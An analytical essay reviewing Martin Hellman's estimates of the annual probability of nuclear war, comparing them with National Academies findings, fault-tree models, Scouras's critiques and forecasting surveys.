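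By the sixtieth anniversary of the crisis, Hellman had less trust in the odds of war that participants had given, because some had reasons to exaggerate the danger and others had reasons to play it down. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) asks readers to judge from the events themselves. He concludes that a crisis like the one in 1962 has more than a 10% chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war, and that humanity would be unlikely to survive ten such crises. If the chance were exactly 10% each time, the chance of getting through ten without a war would be 35%.

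### The simpler estimate

From 2020, Hellman stopped multiplying the probabilities of individual steps and tried to set upper and lower bounds on the annual risk. He began with values that were absurdly high and absurdly low. A risk of 1% a day would mean a 97% chance of war within a year, and a risk of one in a million a year would mean expecting deterrence to work for about a million years. He then moved both bounds inward until he could no longer dismiss them easily.

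That leaves 10% and 0.1% a year. He rejects 10% because decades have passed without a nuclear war. He rejects 0.1% because it implies about 1,000 years of deterrence before a war. At one every 66 years, he would expect about 15 crises like the one in 1962 in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) includes a version of this argument with about ten such crises and 100 lesser ones, comparable to the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis or the 2008 war in Georgia.

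Hellman rules out 10% and 0.1% and settles on 1%. This estimate is rounded to the nearest power of ten, so it covers the range from 0.3% to 3%, where every value is closer in ratio to 1% than to 0.1% or 10%.

Hellman credits Scouras with persuading him to change method. A full risk analysis needs estimates for many steps, and the analyst's biases, including unconscious ones, can affect each estimate. Hellman had also come to think that he should aim for accuracy instead of choosing low figures to avoid sounding alarmist, which helps explain why his numbers went up. The geometric midpoint of his 2008 range is 0.1% a year, which he now rejects as too low.

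The upper bound is solid because it comes from the record. The lower bound again depends on a judgment about how likely a major crisis is to end in full-scale war. The table shows what different estimates of that likelihood imply if a major crisis happens every 66 years and nothing else can start a war.

| Chance that a major crisis ends in war | Annual risk | Chance of at least one war in 15 crises |
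|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy's odds) | 0.015% | 14% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 79% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 50% (Kennedy's upper figure) | 0.8% | almost 100% |

Anyone who agrees with Bundy has no reason to reject a risk of 0.1% a year. Hellman's "more than 10%" is just high enough to rule that out, but it doesn't establish a minimum of 0.3%, which would require a 20% chance of war in each crisis. Even Kennedy's upper figure gives a risk below 1% a year.

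At 1% a year, the risks since 1955 add up to 0.66 expected wars. If the Cuban missile crisis accounts for a third of an expected war, the other third has to come from lesser crises and false alarms. Hellman's rate of 100 lesser crises in 1,000 years implies six or seven since 1955. If those crises accounted for all of the remaining third, each would have needed about a 5% chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war, which seems high for the 2008 war in Georgia. The evidence from 1962 therefore supports the lower part of his range better than the middle.

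Hellman says he informally polled about 1,000 people over ten years, and that the vast majority agreed that 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. William Perry, a former secretary of defense with a doctorate in mathematics, told him in 2021 that he agreed with the 1% estimate. Perry's agreement is some evidence for the estimate. The poll is weaker evidence, because it is hard for anyone to judge a 0.1% risk by feel, and people who hear two bounds are likely to settle between them.

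All of this applies to the years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That October, Hellman compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the new risk to playing it every year the war went on, or about 17% a year. The war continued for at least three more years. At his rate, three years had a 58% chance of passing without a nuclear war, so the fact that none occurred is weak evidence about whether he was right.

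### Danger or safety?

Near misses can also be reassuring. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945, and denies that luck explains why none ended in catastrophe. He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were responsible and careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant." The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Patricia Lewis, who worked on a 2014 study of such cases for the London think tank Chatham House, takes nearly the opposite view, crediting luck and individuals who often disobeyed protocol.

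Hellman answers that people regularly mistake a warning for proof of safety. Before the Challenger disaster, O-rings had burned a third of the way through on earlier shuttle flights, and NASA took this to mean they had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that the rings weren't supposed to burn at all. In 2004 New Orleans ordered an evacuation for Hurricane Ivan, which had a 23% chance of hitting the city but missed. Hellman suspects that the miss is partly why many residents stayed a year later for Katrina, when the chance was 21%.

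These examples show that the mistake is common, but Hellman chose cases that ended in disaster. A safeguard that stops every accident leaves no disaster to cite, so his list can't show how often the reassuring view is correct.

Counting near misses doesn't settle how likely nuclear war was either. If none of Tertrais's 49 episodes led to nuclear war, the average chance of war per episode could still have been as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Over 49 episodes, that allows about three expected wars, the same upper limit that the years without war give on their own. Finding another 50 near misses would roughly double the number of episodes and roughly halve the maximum average risk per episode, so the limit would not change.

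The important questions are why each episode stopped and whether the same thing would happen again. In June 1999, the American general Wesley Clark gave an order at Pristina airport in Kosovo that risked combat with Russian troops. His British subordinate, Mike Jackson, refused, telling him, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Tertrais's argument suggests that careful officers behave this way. Hellman sees the episode as a step in an accident chain that a different officer might have completed. Clark, however, expected the Russians to back down.

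Hellman suggested in 2020 that analysts could estimate what fraction of NATO officers of Jackson's rank would have carried out the order. If nearly all would have refused, the episode was much safer than it looks, and Tertrais is right about it. For the later steps, Hellman pointed to war games, including one that General John Hyten, then head of US nuclear forces, said in 2018 had ended in global nuclear war. Players know that nobody will die, so they may escalate more readily than real leaders would, but there is little other data on the last steps of the chain.

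## How did other researchers and the US government respond?

In December 2019, almost nine years after Hellman's essay came out, Congress ordered a study from the National Academy of Sciences, the body he had named. Section 1674 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019) gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to reach an agreement with the Academy and called for the finished study within a year.

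Congress asked whether "a risk assessment framework is applicable" to nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, but did not ask how large the risk is. It also asked what quantitative and other methods can contribute, what their limits are, and which assumptions about nuclear risk underlie US strategy.

James Scouras, who sat on the Academies' committee, writes in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021) that Hellman's proposal "ultimately led to" the study. He cites the broader 2008 proposal, but what Congress ordered looks more like the 2011 version. The resemblance doesn't show that anyone in Congress had read the essay. Scouras is well placed to know but isn't neutral, because he had been discussing the subject with Hellman since June 2008 and edited the book that contains Hellman's 2021 chapter.

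Those discussions led to the idea that a full study was premature and that someone should first examine whether the risk can be assessed at all. Congress asked a similar question, so the question's modest scope was partly in line with what Hellman wanted.

### What the National Academies concluded

The first report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), does not estimate the risk. The committee considered conflicts over roughly the next ten years between India and Pakistan, and between the United States and either Russia, China or North Korea, but did not try to say how dangerous each one is.

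Several of the National Academies committee's 11 conclusions bear on Hellman's project. The committee found a "fundamental lack of direct evidence" about nuclear war, which leaves little basis for estimating its probability empirically. For some parts of the problem, analysts often have only expert opinion, which reflects the experts' own biases. The committee also concluded that relative risks, which compare one policy with another, may be easier to explain and more useful to decision makers than absolute risks.

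The committee was even more skeptical of a single overall figure, which it thought "may have little or no policy relevance," partly because it is unclear how a number would help officials who can't or won't take in the uncertainty around it. It saw more value in the work of making an estimate, such as laying out the scenarios and finding gaps in the evidence that someone could fill.

The National Academies cite the 2011 essay in a passage on order-of-magnitude estimates, crediting it with Hellman's method of starting from absurdly high and low bounds and moving them inward. Hellman had also briefed the committee, so the committee may have cited the essay for an argument it heard from him later. If the citation is accurate, he was already using bounds in 2011, before his 2020 submission.

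The committee called the method intuitive and noted that it shares the usual problems of expert elicitation. It wrote that the method "merits further investigation" but had not been widely tested. One test could ask people to bound the frequency of rare disasters whose true rate is known, then measure how often they choose the right power of ten. Hellman had argued that an estimate could matter for policy even if it was uncertain by a factor of 100. The committee left that question to the second phase of its study.

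The committee preferred relative risks, but it recognized that analysts generally have to start from an absolute risk to compute them. Suppose that taking missiles off high alert would halve the risk of accidental war but raise the risk of deliberate attack by a fifth. If the accidental risk is 0.2% a year and the deliberate risk is 0.1%, the total falls from 0.3% to 0.22%. If the accidental risk is only 0.02%, the total rises from 0.12% to 0.13%. The relative effects are the same in both cases, but the right policy is different. An analyst could decide using only the ratio between the two risks, but that ratio is nearly as hard to estimate as the risks themselves.

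### What the government was already doing

In the second phase, the committee held classified meetings for seven months to find out who in the government analyzes nuclear risk and how. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the National Academies' expanded public version of the results, reports that the committee found plenty of analysis of narrow questions, such as particular threats or budget choices, but very little of the overall risk of nuclear war.

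The main exception was US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Its analysts assess the "risk of strategic deterrence failure" for each nuclear-armed adversary and update the assessments daily. The commander sends a weekly summary to the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president received at least two briefings on the assessment early in the Russia–Ukraine crisis.

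The assessment differs from what Hellman wanted in two ways. It is qualitative, and Pentagon rules exclude minor conflicts and accidental or inadvertent launches from its scope. Many of Hellman's examples begin with such events, like a refused order at an airport or a submarine crew who think war has started. The committee also criticized the method for paying too little attention to how each side's moves change the other's, which is how a crisis escalates. Other agencies either didn't know about the assessment or dismissed it, and the committee recommended sharing it more widely.

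The committee found a similar gap in the Pentagon's models of the consequences of a war, which concentrate on immediate military effects, such as blast, and omit political and economic effects. The modelers told the committee that nobody had required them to include these effects. US forces must produce a written estimate of collateral damage before using conventional weapons, but the equivalent requirement for nuclear weapons is narrower.

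Hellman got the institution and the mandate he asked for, but the committee only surveyed methods of risk analysis and didn't apply them to deterrence as a whole. It did pass on part of his request. In a shorter public version of the second phase, published in 2023, the National Academies wrote that the government must prioritize "specific assessments of the risks of nuclear weapons use." This endorses risk analysis more strongly than the first report's doubts about an overall number might suggest, but it doesn't call for such a number.

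### Models of how a war could start

Other researchers have worked on the same question without replying to the 2011 essay. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) comes closest to the kind of analysis Hellman called for. It covers one type of war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

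Their model follows the American warning procedure. When one set of sensors, such as satellites, detects a possible attack, operators hold a first conference to investigate. If a second set, such as radar, also detects it, they call a threat assessment conference. If they then have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response. The president has between half an hour and effectively no time to decide, depending on where the missiles seem to come from.

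Barrett and colleagues arrange these steps in a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from the disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. The arithmetic is the same as for Hellman's accident chains. They take the frequency of false alarms from public data on American systems from 1977 to 1983. They give each uncertain input a range of values, then run the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges to get a range of possible answers.

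Barrett and colleagues' results depend heavily on whether leaders would ever believe a false alarm when relations are calm, so they run the model both ways. Suppose crises take up 1% of the time, and false alarms are equally frequent in crisis and calm. If leaders would launch after one in 100 serious false alarms during a crisis, and one in 10,000 otherwise, calm periods would contribute about as much risk as crises. Hellman's estimate is built around a major crisis and leaves out the risk from calm periods.

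Barrett and colleagues' model is more careful than Hellman's, but it shares his main problem, a shortage of data. Their probability of a US–Russian crisis draws on his analysis, which relies heavily on one event, the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. They also assume that Russian warning systems work much like American ones. Nobody has data on how often a president would launch on a false alarm, because no president has done it.

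Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, widen the model to 14 connected scenarios, which they think may cover every way a nuclear war could begin. Some start with an intentional first strike, with or without a preceding crisis or conventional war. In others, a state strikes first because it mistakenly believes it is retaliating, perhaps after a technical fault or a terrorist bomb. They extend the scenario approach of Hellman's 2008 paper and describe it as sound.

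Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including one actual nuclear war, the Second World War, but they did not use them to estimate a probability. They would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, which historians disagree about, and they thought any figure would involve "considerable guesswork" and probably be quite wrong.

Baum and colleagues had far more cases than Hellman did and still declined to estimate the probabilities, which is a reason to be less confident than he was. But anyone setting policy on alert levels or disarmament has to guess at those probabilities, if only implicitly. Baum and colleagues accept this and leave the estimate to later research.

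Their search of the literature found only a handful of earlier attempts to model or quantify the risk. One was a 2013 article by Carl Lundgren, who estimated in retrospect that the expected probability of a nuclear war during the Cold War was above 50%. Over 45 years, that corresponds to a constant risk of more than 1.5% a year. Hellman's 1% a year would give a probability of 36% over the same period. The absence of a war is only weak evidence against Lundgren's estimate, because an event with a 50% chance of happening fails to happen half the time.

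### Scouras on the limits of every method

Scouras gives the most thorough response to Hellman's project, and he is sympathetic without endorsing the numbers. In *Framing the Questions*, the opening chapter of the 2021 book, he collects estimates of the risk of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism and finds all of them questionable. They differ widely and rest on intuition or very simple analysis. He includes Hellman's 2008 figure of 0.2% to 1% a year and credits Hellman for stating a range.

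His main example is a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The answers ranged from 0 to 100%. The most common range was 1–9%, though Scouras notes that only 18 people chose it, and there was an odd second peak at 50–59%. Lugar's office highlighted the average, 29%, but the answers were so scattered that this figure represents almost nobody's view.

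Scouras also noticed that people who judge nuclear risks by intuition tend to settle on either 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition is too coarse to give much more precise estimates. This raises doubts about Hellman's later estimate, which is exactly 1%, and is another reason to give his informal poll little weight.

The closing chapter, Scouras's *Reflections*, reviews four approaches to assessing the risk of nuclear war. Historical case studies show how wars nearly began, often in ways nobody had foreseen, but historians interpret the same cases differently and the future won't repeat them. Formal expert elicitation can reduce bias, but it can't supply knowledge that experts don't have. Risk analysis works well for reactors and spacecraft, but much less well where people adapt to one another. Scouras points out that an Academies panel had sharply criticized the Department of Homeland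 Security's elaborate attempt to apply it to bioterrorism. Nobody has yet used the fourth approach, complex systems theory, to build a detailed model of deterrence.

He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, and rejects the complaint that an honest analysis would be too uncertain to help. If careful experts can't rule out either a high or a low probability, that uncertainty undermines the common belief that the risk is low. This is probably the best defense of Hellman's project, and it doesn't depend on his 1% estimate, though the same uncertainty undermines confidence in a high estimate just as much.

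Scouras disagrees with Hellman about long-term risk. He regards any projection of nuclear risk beyond about a decade as suspect because the world changes too quickly, so he doubts calculations that compound an annual risk over many years until catastrophe is nearly certain. On this view, even a sound estimate of this year's risk would be of little use in estimating the risk over the lifetime of a child born today.

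Scouras also questions whether reducing the risk is as simple as it sounds. Deterrence works partly because any nuclear use might escalate into a catastrophe. Smaller arsenals would make the worst war less destructive, but they might also make war more likely because it would be less terrifying. Scouras thinks we often don't know whether a proposed measure would help or harm overall. Hellman could reply that this is a reason for more analysis, and Scouras would agree.

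### Is a number necessary?

Hellman discussed this in 2021 with Vinton Cerf, who helped design the basic protocols of the internet. Hellman defended a rough estimate of the risk, while Cerf questioned whether a number was needed.

There is a good case for doing without a numerical estimate of the risk. A full-scale nuclear war would be so destructive that cheap precautions are worth taking at almost any plausible probability. A reliable hotline between Washington and Moscow is valuable whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% a year. A contested estimate can even do harm if people argue about the figure and neglect the precautions.

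But this works only for measures that cost little and have no serious downside. It doesn't work for the alert-level example above or for Tepperman's trade-off between nuclear and conventional war, because reducing one danger may increase another. In such cases, the decision depends on the size of the risk, even if nobody can estimate it more precisely than to the nearest power of ten.

### How 1% compares with other estimates

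The estimates are hard to compare because each covers a different event. The Lugar survey's estimate includes a single terrorist bomb, and Hellman's 2008 range includes the use of one weapon in a Cuban-type crisis. His later 1% estimate is for full-scale nuclear war.

A 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower estimates. The institute asked nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at about 5%, and the median superforecaster at about 1%.

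The last column of the table converts each estimate to a constant annual risk, counting 21 years from 2024 to 2045.

| Estimate | Event | Chance given | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | At least one weapon used in a Cuban-type crisis | 0.2–1% a year | 0.2–1% |
| Hellman, from 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% a year, to the nearest power of ten | 0.3–3% |
| Lugar survey, average | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 29% in 10 years | 3.4% |
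| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | Above 50% | Above 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |

At 1% a year, the chance of a full-scale war by 2045 would be 19%, nearly four times the experts' figure and 19 times the superforecasters'. The forecasters' figures also cover wars that could kill more than 10 million people without being the full-scale war Hellman has in mind, such as one between India and Pakistan, so their probability for his event should be even lower. The median expert's estimate is a little below the bottom of Hellman's range, and the median superforecaster's is well below it.

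This is the clearest evidence that 1% is too high, but it isn't decisive. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they may be less accurate about a catastrophe that has never happened. The experts have little direct evidence either, which is the problem the Academies described. Even so, the experts' estimate of 0.24% a year implies a time horizon of about 400 years, and the superforecasters' 0.05% implies about 2,000. Both are much shorter than the 10,000 years that Hellman suspected most people would insist on.
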